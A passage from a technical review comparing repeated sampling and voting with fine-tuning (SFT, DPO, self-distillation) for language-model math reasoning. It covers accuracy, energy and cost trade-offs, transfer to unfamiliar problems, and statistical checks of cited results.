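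The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite improved up to about ten answers and got slightly worse beyond fifteen. Loo attributes the decline to stray wrong solutions on problems the model already solves reliably. That would be unlikely with an ordinary vote, which becomes more reliable on such problems as answers are added. But Loo had a second language model read the solutions and choose the most consistent answer, and that model may be less accurate with a longer list. The test used only 250 problems, so each is worth 0.4 percentage points and a slight decline could be chance.

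In *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, Mehta (2026) compared four models that were new at the start of 2026 on 100 GSM8K problems. The costs below are Mehta's estimates for each model's full run of 26 answers per problem.

| Model | 1 answer (%) | Vote of 5 (%) | Vote of 20 (%) | Cost (US dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78.0 | 90.0 | 86.0 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.0 | 74.3 | 74.3 | 50 |
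| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.0 | 86.0 | 83.0 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 98.0 | 2 |

Each answer cost roughly 0.1 cents for DeepSeek and Gemini, 0.6 cents for GPT-5.2 and 1.9 cents for Claude. No model did better with 20 answers than with five. The only statistically significant change in accuracy was GPT-5.2's 12-point gain from a vote among five answers.

The starting scores are suspiciously low, though. Mehta cut off every answer at 1,024 tokens and, if no answer appeared in a recognisable form, took the last number in the text, so some of the gains and losses may come from cut-off or misread answers. Claude's score of 74.3 per cent is also impossible with 100 problems, so some must be missing from the result. The table is weak evidence that voting harms Claude, and fairly good evidence that sampling 20 answers is poor value on easy problems.

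Weaker models gain much more from extra answers. In *Sample Count Is Not Enough*, Kashaniyan and Jannesari (2026) measured accuracy on 500 GSM8K problems with up to eight answers per problem. Qwen2.5-1.5B went from 51.4 per cent with one answer to 61.2 with four and 69.8 with eight. Phi-3-mini went from 81.4 to 86.8 and 89.8. For Qwen, answers five to eight added 8.6 points, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro could have gained even with perfect selection. A user should therefore measure a model's gains on the actual task before choosing $n$.

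### Computation and waiting time

Under the formula, eight answers cost eight times as much as one. This is about right for people who buy access to a model, since they usually pay by the token. On a user's own hardware, eight answers can cost much less than eight times as much, because a GPU can work on several answers at once.

Kashaniyan and Jannesari measured the energy a GPU used to answer GSM8K questions. With all eight answers in one batch, Phi-3-mini used 1,286 joules per question, 2.0 times the 631 joules it used for a single answer. Qwen2.5-1.5B used 975 joules, 1.6 times the 596 it used for a single answer. Generating eight answers instead of one increased the time per question from 5.1 to 8.9 seconds for Phi-3-mini (1.8 times as long) and from 5.3 to 7.6 seconds for Qwen (1.5 times as long).

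If cost were proportional to energy use, the break-even point in the example would rise from 13,300 questions to between about 90,000 and 146,000. This range probably overstates the advantage of sampling, because a GPU that generates one answer at a time is mostly idle. A service with many users can fill the spare capacity with other users' questions, which makes single answers cheaper too.

The saving disappears if the program requests the answers one at a time. In a separate experiment on Nvidia's A100 processor, generating eight answers in eight separate calls used 4.6 times as much energy as generating them in one call with Phi-3-mini, and 4.9 times as much with Qwen. The slowest 5 per cent of questions took about six times as long. Splitting the eight answers into two calls of four used about 1.6 times as much energy as one call. The same number of answers with the same accuracy can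 therefore take very different amounts of energy and time, but many papers on repeated sampling report only the number of answers.

Waiting time grows even more slowly with larger batches. Wang, Zhang and Wang (2026) found in *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking* that generating 128 answers in parallel took only two to three times as long as generating one. GPU memory often limits how many answers can run at once, since each unfinished answer needs its own space. The vote also has to wait for the longest answer, and *Parallel-Probe* (2026) reports that parallel solutions to the same problem vary widely in length.

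Other jobs on the same GPU also affect the measured energy use. *ATEST* (2026), by the same two researchers, found that four answers to a GSM8K question used 122 joules on an idle A100 and 456 on a busy one. Their method counts all the energy the GPU draws while answering, so part of the increase is energy used by the other jobs.

### Stopping when the answers agree

A program that draws answers one at a time can stop once further answers can't change the result. With five votes and only two possible answers, it can stop as soon as either answer has three votes. If the model is right 60 per cent of the time, it draws 4.1 answers on average, and if the model is right 95 per cent of the time, 3.2.

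Looser rules, such as Adaptive-Consistency (Aggarwal and colleagues, 2023), stop sampling once the leading answer is unlikely to be overtaken. Loo cites up to 7.9 times fewer answers for a loss of less than 0.1 per cent in accuracy, and a saving of about 70 per cent for a similar method from 2024.

*Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) reduces the number of answers further by combining a solution in words with one written as a short computer program. If the two agree, the method can stop. Their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement between two similar solutions, because different kinds of solution are less likely to share a mistake. In one set of results, the method needed 2.3 answers per GSM8K problem, against 4.7 for adaptive consistency, and scored 96.6 per cent against 96.0. On MATH it needed 6.4 answers against 9.1, with accuracy almost unchanged.

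Early stopping weakens the cost argument for fine-tuning. In the example where $F$ is 93 dollars, fine-tuning breaks even at about 25,000 questions if the user pays for 4.7 answers per question instead of eight, and at about 72,000 if the user pays for 2.3.

The disadvantage is that a program has to check some answers before deciding whether to draw more, so it loses much of the benefit of batching. Wang, Zhang and Wang tested four methods of this kind with Qwen3-4B. Compared with a full parallel vote, the methods used 12 to 29 per cent of the memory on MATH-500 but took 2.3 to 3.8 times as long on AIME 2025.

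Their alternative, LANBO, uses a small network to predict how many answers a question needs from the model's internal state after it has processed the question. The model then writes all the answers at once. On MATH-500, this took 45 per cent of the time and 20 per cent of the memory of the full vote, and accuracy fell from 92.9 to 92.1 per cent. The savings are this large because most questions need few answers. With Qwen3-4B on MATH-500, the average question needed only 6 per cent of the number of answers that gave the best accuracy on the whole test.

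Kashaniyan and Jannesari's ATEST system uses both the votes and the state of the GPU to decide when to stop sampling. It draws one answer, then goes up to three, four, six and eight. Before each step, it simulates how much the extra answers would strengthen the vote and predicts the energy they would use, and it stops if the gain per joule is too small. This version needs no preparation. A second version, which chooses the number of answers in advance, first had to draw 176,000 answers on four sets of questions, which took 5.7 GPU-hours. This is a fixed cost like $F$, and the user has to repeat this work for a new model or a new type of question.

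Under a changing load and a fixed energy budget, the step-by-step version answered every GSM8K question and got 62.6 per cent right, using an average of 1.6 answers per question. A fixed vote of four answers got 36.4 per cent right, mainly because it left half the questions unanswered to stay within its budget. With no other jobs on the processor, the fixed vote used the least energy per correct answer on three of the four tests.

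### Several answers or one longer one

A reasoning model can also use more computation by writing a longer chain of working. Many current models have an effort setting that controls the length of this chain. A user with a fixed number of tokens must choose between one long answer and a vote over several short ones.

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, compared lengthening one chain of reasoning with sampling several, using small models fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. To lengthen a chain, they blocked the model from finishing and inserted the word "Wait". The 1.5-billion-parameter model normally used 385 tokens on a GSM8K problem and scored 82.2 per cent. Its accuracy rose to 87.3 per cent at 1,100 tokens but fell to 70.3 per cent at about 16,000. When they divided the 16,000 tokens among separate chains and took a vote, accuracy was about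 92 per cent.

This is a harsh test of long chains, because the models were not trained to continue after they had finished. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) tested a different kind of long chain, in which models answered each AIME 2025 problem up to eight times in a row and could see their earlier answers. A vote over the same number of independent answers did better, especially for the open models.

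The researchers looked for the cause of the gap between successive and independent answers by removing one difference at a time. Taking a vote over the successive answers didn't close it. Long inputs weren't the cause either, since adding as many as 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code left accuracy on programming problems about the same. The remaining explanation was a lack of variety. After seeing its own answer, a model did much less new working and often repeated itself. On one problem, Qwen3-14B gave the wrong answer 147 in its seventh attempt and repeated it in almost the same words in its eighth. The later attempts were also shorter, so the independent answers used more tokens in total, which favoured them even though the number of answers was the same.

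One long run can do better than many short ones when each step provides new information. *Frontier-Eng* (2026) used engineering tasks in which the model repeatedly improves a design and gets a score for it. With 256 steps in total, a single run had a relative score of 1.00, while the best of 16 runs of 16 steps scored 0.91. A mathematics problem without a checker gives no such feedback between attempts.

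Training also determines how long a model's reasoning chain can grow before extra length stops helping. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) distinguishes models that stop improving at about the greatest length they used in training from models that keep improving beyond it. Tillman puts early reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1 in the first group, and thinks developers began to master the second kind only within the past year. Voting lets models in the first group use more computation after longer chains stop helping. For models in the second group, a higher effort setting may remain better value than voting at larger computation budgets.

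These comparisons are only fair if the total number of tokens is fixed, because the same number of answers can take very different amounts of computation. Fine-tuning can cause this problem by making answers longer. In Kashaniyan and Jannesari's test, a vote among eight answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B used about 2,200 tokens and scored 69.8 per cent on GSM8K. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* reports that the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions scored 85.0 per cent with one answer of 2,533 tokens. That is over nine times the length of one Qwen2.5-1.5B answer, so by the cost formula fine-tuning never makes up for its training computation against a vote of eight. The fine-tuned model is still 15 points more accurate for a similar number of tokens. The two models had different pretraining, so fine-tuning may not explain the whole gap.

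The token limit on each answer matters as much as the total number of tokens. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, changing only the limit per answer. Accuracy was 51.6 per cent at 256 tokens, where 59 per cent of answers were cut off, and 93.2 per cent at 1,024. With the model's long reasoning mode on, a limit of 256 tokens left no room for a final answer, and accuracy was 8.4 per cent. A budget of 1,024 tokens can therefore cover one complete answer or four answers, most of them unfinished, and a vote over those four would be a poor test of voting.

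## Does a fine-tuned model get worse on other mathematical problems?

Fine-tuning sometimes makes a model worse at mathematical problems unlike its training data, but more often it maintains or improves accuracy on them. Accuracy has dropped after SFT and self-distillation as well as DPO. Many of the reported drops are small enough to be due to chance.

A lower score on another test indicates poor transfer only if the model kept or improved its accuracy on the kind of problem it trained on. If accuracy falls on both, the training run has damaged the model. The size of the test also matters, because on 254 questions a difference of four percentage points is about ten questions, and two equally good models could easily differ by that much.

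### From school problems to harder ones

The earliest evidence is from 2024 and mainly of historical interest, because its models are several generations old. In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) trained the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on GSM8K and tested it on the algebra problems in MATH. They first fine-tuned it on GSM8K's human-written solutions, then trained it for several more rounds on its own sampled answers, using SFT on the right answers, DPO on pairs of right and wrong answers, or the two in alternation.

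Accuracy on GSM8K was 61.8 per cent after the first SFT stage. The best later models reached 68.9 per cent with repeated SFT, 71.0 with repeated DPO and 72.8 with alternation between the two. On MATH algebra, repeated SFT and alternation lowered accuracy, while repeated DPO raised it. Wu and colleagues published the algebra results only as a chart, so the exact changes are unclear.

They argue that DPO's gain came mostly from easier problems. To show this, they compared accuracy on MATH's easiest level, $A_1$, with accuracy on its hardest, $A_5$:

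$$\text{group disparity} = \frac{A_1 - A_5}{A_1}$$

Disparity rose under repeated DPO, and the paper concludes that the model improved "at the expense of solving more complex" problems. The rise doesn't establish that, because disparity can increase without any loss on hard problems. For example, if accuracy goes from 50 to 60 per cent at level 1 and stays at 10 per cent at level 5, disparity rises from 0.80 to 0.83.

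Wu and colleagues also checked whether the extra rounds had taught the model to solve new problems. They took the test problems that a later model got right with greedy decoding and the first-round model got wrong, and drew up to 64 answers to each from the first-round model. At least one answer was right for nearly all of these problems, so the later rounds had mainly made the model more likely to give answers it could already reach. A user with a reliable way to choose among samples could have had much of the gain without the later rounds.

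Wu and colleagues also drew 50 answers per problem and found that the answers became less varied in wording, meaning and equations over the rounds, whether they were right or wrong. Variety in equations is low if, for example, all 50 solutions to the problem about Natalia's clips contain only the same two equations, 48 ÷ 2 = 24 and 48 + 24 = 72.

In contrast, alternating SFT and DPO on GSM8K raised the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2's accuracy on MATH. Wu and colleagues suggest that transfer improves with a model's size, but they also trained this model differently, using LoRA, which reduces the computing resources needed by freezing the original weights and training a small set of added ones. Either the model's size or the training method could explain the result.

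In *PORT*, Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2024) also trained on GSM8K, fine-tuning the 11-billion-parameter Falcon2 model, and tested the result on AQuA's multiple-choice algebra problems. To make pairs for DPO, they went through the human-written solutions step by step and replaced the digits with random ones. For the step "48/2 = 24" in Natalia's problem, one rejected version was "32/4 = 19".

| Model | GSM8K (%) | AQuA (%) | AQuA questions right, of 254 |
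|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 54.7 | 31.5 | 80 |
| After SFT | 55.4 | 30.7 | 78 |
| After SFT and DPO | 58.9 | 35.0 | 89 |

Lahlou and colleagues take the lower AQuA score after SFT as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the model fitted its training examples too closely, but the drop is only two questions. After one pass through the training data instead of three, the SFT model scored 33.5 per cent and answered five more questions correctly than the untrained model.

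The gain from DPO also depends on how the rejected steps are made. Lahlou and colleagues tried nine ways of making them, and AQuA scores ranged from 29.6 to 35.0 per cent, with four of the nine below the untrained model. One of the two versions that reached 35.0 per cent had lowered accuracy on GSM8K to 51.4 per cent. Neither SFT's loss nor DPO's gain on AQuA is convincing. Li's comparison supports this, since the choice of training method barely affected MATH scores.

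### From competition problems to university ones

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models*, trained seven models on the 7,500 MATH training problems using Direct Advantage Policy Optimization (DAPO). An unrelated reinforcement learning method has the same abbreviation.

It first trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the chance that an unfinished solution will end in the right answer. The language model then writes several possible next steps for each unfinished solution. The advantage $\hat A$ of a step is the critic's estimate after that step minus the average estimate for all the possible steps. Training minimises the average of

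$$\left(\frac{\hat A}{\beta} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}\right)^2$$

where $s$ is the unfinished solution and $a$ is the next step. With $\beta = 0.01$, a step with an advantage of 0.02 has a target of 2 nats, so training tries to make it about 7.4 times as likely as under the reference model. This uses the same ratio as DPO but needs no pairs.

The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points. Olympiad Bench and College Math are further tests of competition and university mathematics.

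| Model | MATH | GSM8K | Minerva | Olympiad Bench | College Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Math-Llama | +5.0 | +6.1 | +1.8 | +3.7 | +1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | +4.2 | +1.5 | −2.9 | +3.9 | 0 or +1.6 |
| OpenO1-Llama-8B | +7.6 | +2.8 | +0.4 | +4.6 | +3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B Instruct | +1.8 | +0.3 | +3.7 | +2.3 | +0.4 |
| Qwen2-Math-7B Instruct | +1.0 | +0.1 | −2.6 | +2.7 | +0.6 |
| Skywork-O1-Open-Llama 8B | +1.7 | +1.2 | +3.7 | +1.7 | −0.1 |
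| Qwen2.5-Math-7B Instruct | +1.4 | +0.4 | +1.5 | +2.3 | −0.7 |

Of the 28 results on tests other than MATH, at least 23 are gains. One entry is uncertain because Liu and colleagues list a gain of 1.6 points but print the same accuracy before and after training. The largest losses are on Minerva, where Llama 3.1 got eight fewer of the 272 questions right and Qwen2-Math got seven fewer. A second round of training reduced Qwen2-Math's loss to five. The other five models improved on Minerva, so the two losses may well be due to chance.

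### From mixed training to simple word problems

AddSub, ASDiv and SVAMP are easier than MATH, so a model that handles competition problems might be expected to keep its accuracy on them. In 2025, Xu and colleagues tested this with four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters that had already had SFT on synthetic mathematics problems. They then did preference training on problems based on GSM8K and MATH, comparing plain DPO with their own method, Full-Step-DPO, which weights each step by how sound it appears. They also tested the models on GSM-IC, a set of word problems with irrelevant facts. The table gives changes in percentage points.

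| Model | Method | GSM8K | SVAMP | AddSub | ASDiv | GSM-IC, two steps | GSM-IC, more steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral 7B | plain DPO | −7.0 | −6.4 | −33.2 | −7.4 | −17.4 | −11.3 |
| MetaMath-Mistral 7B | Full-Step-DPO | +3.7 | +2.6 | +2.0 | +2.7 | −2.0 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | plain DPO | −16.2 | −10.6 | −28.4 | −10.8 | −16.0 | −13.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | Full-Step-DPO | +3.5 | +0.1 | +0.4 | +1.4 | +2.0 | +2.1 |
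| DeepSeekMath 7B | plain DPO | +0.9 | +0.9 | −1.0 | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | Full-Step-DPO | +1.5 | +1.7 | −1.0 | +0.2 | +2.4 | +0.1 |
| Qwen2 7B | plain DPO | −61.0 | −65.2 | −67.1 | −64.6 | −63.6 | −62.1 |
| Qwen2 7B | Full-Step-DPO | +1.0 | +0.8 | +0.4 | +0.8 | −0.1 | +1.1 |

The largest drops are the least useful evidence about transfer, because the model also got much worse on problems like those it was trained on. Plain DPO cut Qwen2's accuracy from 88.3 to 27.3 per cent on GSM8K, which resembles its training problems, and by about as much on every other set of word problems. One possible cause is that plain DPO can make right solutions less likely, as Pang and colleagues found, but Xu and colleagues don't investigate this. Xu and colleagues also used plain DPO as the baseline for their own method, and may not have found the best settings for it.

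The AddSub results are better evidence of a transfer loss. MetaMath-Mistral and Llama 3 both lost the most accuracy on AddSub, the simplest test. Plain DPO lowered MetaMath-Mistral's score by 7.0 points on GSM8K but by 33.2 on AddSub, a loss of about 131 of 395 problems, which is far too many for chance. Llama 3 also lost much more on AddSub than on GSM8K.

Other forms of preference training did little or no harm on the same problems. Full-Step-DPO raised accuracy in 17 of the 20 results outside GSM8K, and its largest loss was 2.0 points. Step-DPO, which compares single steps, changed each model's average over the five tests by no more than 0.3 points. Even plain DPO changed DeepSeekMath's accuracy by no more than a point on any of the tests.

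### From competition problems to school ones: a worked case

A fine-tuning project from May 2026, *A 7B math fine-tune on 8× H100* (Saha, 2026), improved a model's results on competition problems but worsened them on school ones. Saha started from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and trained it on problems from NuminaMath-TIR, a collection in the style of competition mathematics.

Saha generated the training data by sampling three solutions to each problem from the model itself. He kept one correct solution per problem for SFT, 3,663 in all, and made 1,961 DPO pairs from problems with both a correct and an incorrect solution. The first sampling attempt yielded only 270 pairs from 5,000 problems because a fixed random seed made the three solutions to each problem almost identical. Removing the seed and raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 produced 1,243 pairs from the same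 problems.

The table gives accuracy in per cent with greedy decoding. MathNet is another set of hard problems.

| Test | Questions | Before training | After SFT | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 200 | 85.0 | 79.5 | 81.0 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 60.0 | 73.8 | 73.8 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 60 | 5.0 | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| MathNet | 500 | 23.6 | 34.0 | 35.0 |

The drop on GSM8K came at the SFT stage. DPO changed almost nothing because training failed to increase the margin in the DPO loss. In the training log, the margin was −0.026 after 60 very small updates, slightly below its starting value. Saha infers from the identical totals on MATH-500 and AIME that DPO didn't change any answers there, although a few changes could have cancelled out. Either way, the project provides no evidence about how DPO affects transfer.

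#### Could the loss be chance?

The untrained model got 170 of the 200 GSM8K problems right and the SFT model got 159. If the two scores came from separate groups of problems, the usual test would divide the difference by its standard error:

$$z = \frac{0.850 - 0.795}{\sqrt{2 \times 0.8225 \times 0.1775 / 200}} \approx 1.4$$

The 0.8225 is the average of the two accuracies, and 0.1775 is one minus that. Two equally accurate models would differ by at least this much about 15 per cent of the time, so the loss could be due to chance. The same calculation for the gain on MATH-500 gives a $z$ of 4.6, which is very unlikely to arise by chance.

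Both models answered the same 200 problems, however, so a paired test is more informative. McNemar's test counts only the problems that one model got right and the other got wrong. These are either losses (right before training, wrong after) or gains (wrong before, right after). If training had made no difference to accuracy, each would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain.

The losses must outnumber the gains by 11, but the total number of problems that changed could be anything from 11 to 71, and the verdict depends on it:

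| Problems lost | Problems gained | Chance of a split at least this uneven |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 15 | 4 | 1.9% |
| 18 | 7 | 4.3% |
| 21 | 10 | 7.1% |
| 31 | 20 | 16% |

The loss is significant at the usual 5 per cent level if 25 or fewer problems changed. Saha has published the results for every problem, so anyone can count how many changed.

#### Could the token limit explain it?

Saha blames the loss on a limit of 2,048 tokens per answer. On this account, training on competition solutions made the model write longer answers even to school problems, and some reached the limit before giving a final answer. This is plausible, but Saha doesn't report how many answers were unfinished. Repeating the test with a higher limit would help settle this. Saha suggests a limit of 4,096 as a remedy for the loss, but contradicts this by expecting the higher limit to raise every score without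 changing the comparison between models.

The limit casts more doubt on the gains. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, measured the same model without fine-tuning at 92.2 per cent on MATH-500, compared with 60.0 in Saha's test. The low limit, perhaps together with greedy decoding, probably accounts for most of that gap. Saha's SFT stage also used sequences of at most 2,048 tokens, so it may mainly have taught the model to finish within the limit. The 13.8-point gain on MATH-500 might shrink or disappear if both models could finish their answers.

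#### What the project cost

The fixed cost of $93 in the earlier break-even example comes from this project. Saha rented eight H100 processors at $26.33 an hour for about three and a half hours:

| Item | Cost (US dollars) |
|---|---|
| Sampling the training solutions | 44 |
| Set-up, idle time and uploads | 31 |
| DPO | 7 |
| Testing | 6 |
| SFT | 5 |

The two training stages cost $12 in total, and sampling cost nearly four times as much. The training total understates what a developer would spend to get a working model because it excludes at least one earlier run that failed. In that run, the software packed 2,439 short examples into so few sequences that each pass through the data produced only six updates.

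The break-even formula also assumes that the fine-tuned model is accurate enough to replace a vote. If the GSM8K loss is real, the model never breaks even for a homework website for school problems, because a single answer from it is less accurate than one from the original.

#### Other results in this direction

Other models improved on GSM8K after training on harder problems. All seven of Liu and colleagues' models gained between 0.1 and 6.1 points on it after training on MATH. Lahlou and colleagues trained Falcon2 on AQuA's algebra problems, which raised its GSM8K accuracy by 0.2 points with SFT and by 3.0 points with DPO on altered digits.

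Lu, Zhu and Yu (2026), in *Hard Negative Sample–Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models*, found a small loss on MATH, the harder of their two tests. They trained three 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on pairs from a pool of about 600,000 solutions, mostly to competition-style problems. When they paired right and wrong solutions at random, accuracy rose by 0.6 to 0.8 points on GSM8K and fell by 0.8 to 1.1 points on MATH. These are averages over five training runs, and the losses are three to four times their standard errors, so differences between runs are unlikely to explain the losses.

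Choosing the pairs differently turned the loss into a gain. Lu and colleagues used a program to find wrong solutions that looked nearly right, and gave the most informative pairs extra weight in training. The same models then gained 1.5 to 1.9 points on MATH and 2.3 to 3.8 on GSM8K. Lu and colleagues suggest that random pairs lower scores on MATH because faulty working can lead to a right answer and mostly sound working can lead to a wrong one.

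### When training shortens the working

Kim and colleagues found much larger losses in self-distillation, a method that trains a model to imitate itself. One copy, the teacher, sees extra information, such as a correct solution to the problem. The other copy, the student, sees only the problem. Training makes the student's predictions more like the teacher's by minimising

$$\sum_{t}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x, c, y_{<t})\big)$$

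where $x$ is the problem, $c$ is the extra information and $y_{<t}$ is what the student has written before token $t$. Training holds the teacher's side fixed and adjusts only the student's.

They first measured how the extra information changes the model's working, using 100 competition problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the model in Saha's project, solved between one-eighth and one-half of the time. Without help, the model got 30 per cent right and used an average of 13,054 tokens per answer, including about 183 words of doubt such as "wait", "maybe" and "check". With a full solution in the prompt, it got 98 per cent right and averaged 1,873 tokens, with about nine such words.

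Kim and colleagues then used SFT to train the model on 800 of its own correct solutions. One version learned from solutions the model had written without help, which averaged about 12,000 tokens, and the other from solutions it had written with the answer in view, which averaged about 2,000. The table gives accuracy in per cent. AMC is a US competition that is easier than AIME.

| Test | Before training | After SFT on long, unaided solutions | After SFT on short, aided solutions |
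|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 54.8 | 51.0 | 20.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 37.9 | 40.0 | 12.7 |
| AMC 2023 | 89.1 | 87.7 | 57.0 |
| MATH-500 | 92.2 | 90.9 | 65.5 |

Every training solution in both sets was correct, but training on the short ones lowered the model's accuracy by 25 to 35 points. The model had been given the answers when it wrote the short solutions, and it learned to write just as confidently without them. The proportional drop was largest on the harder exams. The model kept 71 per cent of its accuracy on MATH-500 but only 37 per cent on AIME 2024.

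This experiment has no accuracy figures for the training problems, so we can't tell poor transfer from general damage. Kim and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments are more informative. They compared GRPO with SDPO, a form of self-distillation that doesn't use preference pairs, despite its name. Both methods used about 17,000 competition problems.

GRPO raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy from 54.7 to 56.0 per cent on AIME 2024 and from 89.3 to 91.1 per cent on AMC 2023. SDPO with full solutions lowered accuracy by about 40 per cent on AIME and 15 per cent on AMC, though Kim and colleagues don't say whether these are percentage points or relative losses. SDPO also did worse than GRPO on the training problems, so some of the damage was not specific to AIME and AMC.

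Their clearest case of a transfer loss is Qwen3-8B with its long reasoning mode on. In one version of SDPO, the teacher saw the written solution but not the long reasoning that led to it. This version did about as well as GRPO on the training problems, but its accuracy on AIME 2024 kept falling during training.

The harm also depends on the range of training problems. According to TechTalks' *The paradox of LLM self-distillation*, SDPO reached high training scores with 1 to 128 training problems, and its answers were up to eight times shorter than GRPO's. When trained on hundreds or thousands of varied problems, it lost accuracy on unfamiliar tests, while GRPO improved as the training set grew.

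Saha fine-tuned the same starting model, also on fairly short solutions, though the model wrote these without seeing the answers. If that training shortened the model's working on hard problems, testing without the token limit might turn Saha's gain on MATH-500 into a loss.

### Training on a narrow skill without a loss

Specialised training doesn't have to reduce a model's accuracy on other problems. In *INSPIRE*, Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026) taught models to reason from examples and counterexamples, as when the number 9 disproves the claim that every odd number above 1 is prime. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and the 1.5B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5-Math on 1,275 proof problems, using two stages of DPO. The first stage favoured solutions that used examples, and the second favoured correct ones.

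On CounterMath, a test of this skill, the models' scores for judging statements true or false rose by 3.3 to 9.0 points. None of the three models did worse on GSM8K, MATH-500, AIME 2024, Chinese entrance exam questions or a set of college mathematics questions. On GSM8K the gains were 0.5, 0.5 and 1.1 points. On AIME, two models stayed the same and the third solved two more of the 30 problems. Each result comes from a single training run, so the gains may be due to chance.

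For some of the INSPIRE training solutions, the model read a reference solution and wrote its own version, much like the procedure that did so much damage in Kim and colleagues' experiment. The outcome probably differed partly because these models already write short solutions, so they had little long, exploratory working to lose. The procedure also supplied only four of the 20 candidate solutions to each problem in the first stage. The model wrote the other 16 without help, and DPO compared candidates instead of training the model to copy the aided ones.

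## Do voting and best-of-n hold up better on unfamiliar problems?

Sampling doesn't change a model's weights, so it can't make the model's single answers less accurate. If voting doesn't help on a new kind of problem, the user can go back to single answers and has wasted only the compute used for the extra samples.

The gain from sampling may not carry over to unfamiliar problems. Voting depends on how often the model's most common answer is right, and best-of-n depends on how well a verifier can judge the answers. Both conditions can change with the type of problem.

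### Voting without any training

The 2022 experiment that introduced self-consistency voting is still a useful test of how broadly the method works, though its models are out of date. Without any fine-tuning, Wang and colleagues sampled 40 answers per problem and compared the vote with a single greedy answer. The table gives the accuracy of each in per cent.

| Model | AddSub | ASDiv | SVAMP | AQuA | GSM8K |
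|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL2, 20B | 18.2 → 24.8 | 16.9 → 21.5 | 12.6 → 19.4 | 23.6 → 26.9 | 4.1 → 7.3 |
| LaMDA, 137B | 52.9 → 63.5 | 49.0 → 58.2 | 38.9 → 53.3 | 17.7 → 26.8 | 17.1 → 27.7 |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-001) | 57.2 → 67.8 | 52.7 → 61.9 | 39.8 → 54.5 | 18.9 → 25.6 | 14.6 → 23.4 |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) | 89.4 → 91.6 | 80.1 → 87.8 | 75.8 → 86.8 | 39.8 → 52.0 | 60.1 → 78.0 |
| PaLM, 540B | 91.9 → 93.7 | 74.0 → 81.9 | 79.0 → 86.6 | 35.8 → 48.3 | 56.5 → 74.4 |

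Voting raised every model's accuracy on all five sets, by between 1.8 and 17.9 percentage points, and also on a sixth set, MultiArith. The gains were smallest where a model was already close to the maximum or was very weak. Voting removed 41 per cent of PaLM's errors on GSM8K but only 19 per cent on AQuA, where PaLM's starting accuracy was much lower.

The models were not fine-tuned, so none of these sets was in-distribution or out-of-distribution for them in the usual sense. The results show that voting works without a training set that resembles the test, which is its main advantage over fine-tuning. They don't show that the gain stays the same on harder problems.

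One part of the experiment did include a deliberate shift. The task was to join the last letters of the words in a name, and the prompt's examples used two-word names while the test used four-word names. Voting raised PaLM's accuracy from 65.8 to 70.8 per cent, but UL2 got every name wrong with or without it.

### Harder and reworded problems

Voting helps less on harder problems. In Althoubi's tests, a vote over eight answers removed about a quarter of the errors on MATH-500. On the other four benchmarks (AIME, AMC and two sets of multiple-choice questions), it removed 16 per cent of reasoning models' errors and 9 per cent of other models' errors. Voting is most likely to fail on problems that a model gets wrong more than half the time. Averaged over all five benchmarks, these made up 37 per cent of problems for the Qwen3 models without long reasoning and 14 per cent with it.

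*When Self-Consistency Backfires* compared voting with single answers on each question in GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. A vote over 64 answers was less accurate than a single answer on 56.6 per cent of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7 per cent for Llama 3 8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2 to 36.9 per cent for Qwen and from 27.3 to 31.3 per cent for Llama, because the gains were larger than the losses, though fewer. Voting can lower accuracy by at most 10 points on a question that a model gets right 10 per cent of the time, but can raise it by 40 points on one that the model gets right 60 per cent of the time.

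The user can't reliably detect these questions by checking how much the answers agree. Wang and colleagues found that agreement was a good guide to accuracy on GSM8K, but on GPQA Diamond the most common answer was right only 52.5 per cent of the time even where Qwen's answers agreed most. For Llama the figure was 28.6 per cent, barely better than guessing. GPQA Diamond's science questions have few possible answers, so wrong answers coincide more easily than in most mathematics.

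Rewording can have a similar effect on simple problems. *GSM-Plus* (2024) tested 25 models on altered versions of school word problems and found that accuracy dropped significantly on problems they had solved in the original wording. Suppose Natalia's problem also mentions that her sister gave her 10 clips, and 60 per cent of a model's solutions wrongly add them and answer 82. The more answers the user draws, the more often the vote returns 82, so voting now makes the model's answers worse even though its weights haven't changed.

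### A verifier has its own training data

A learned verifier is usually a fine-tuned language model, so like any other fine-tuned model it can transfer badly, even when the answering model is unchanged.

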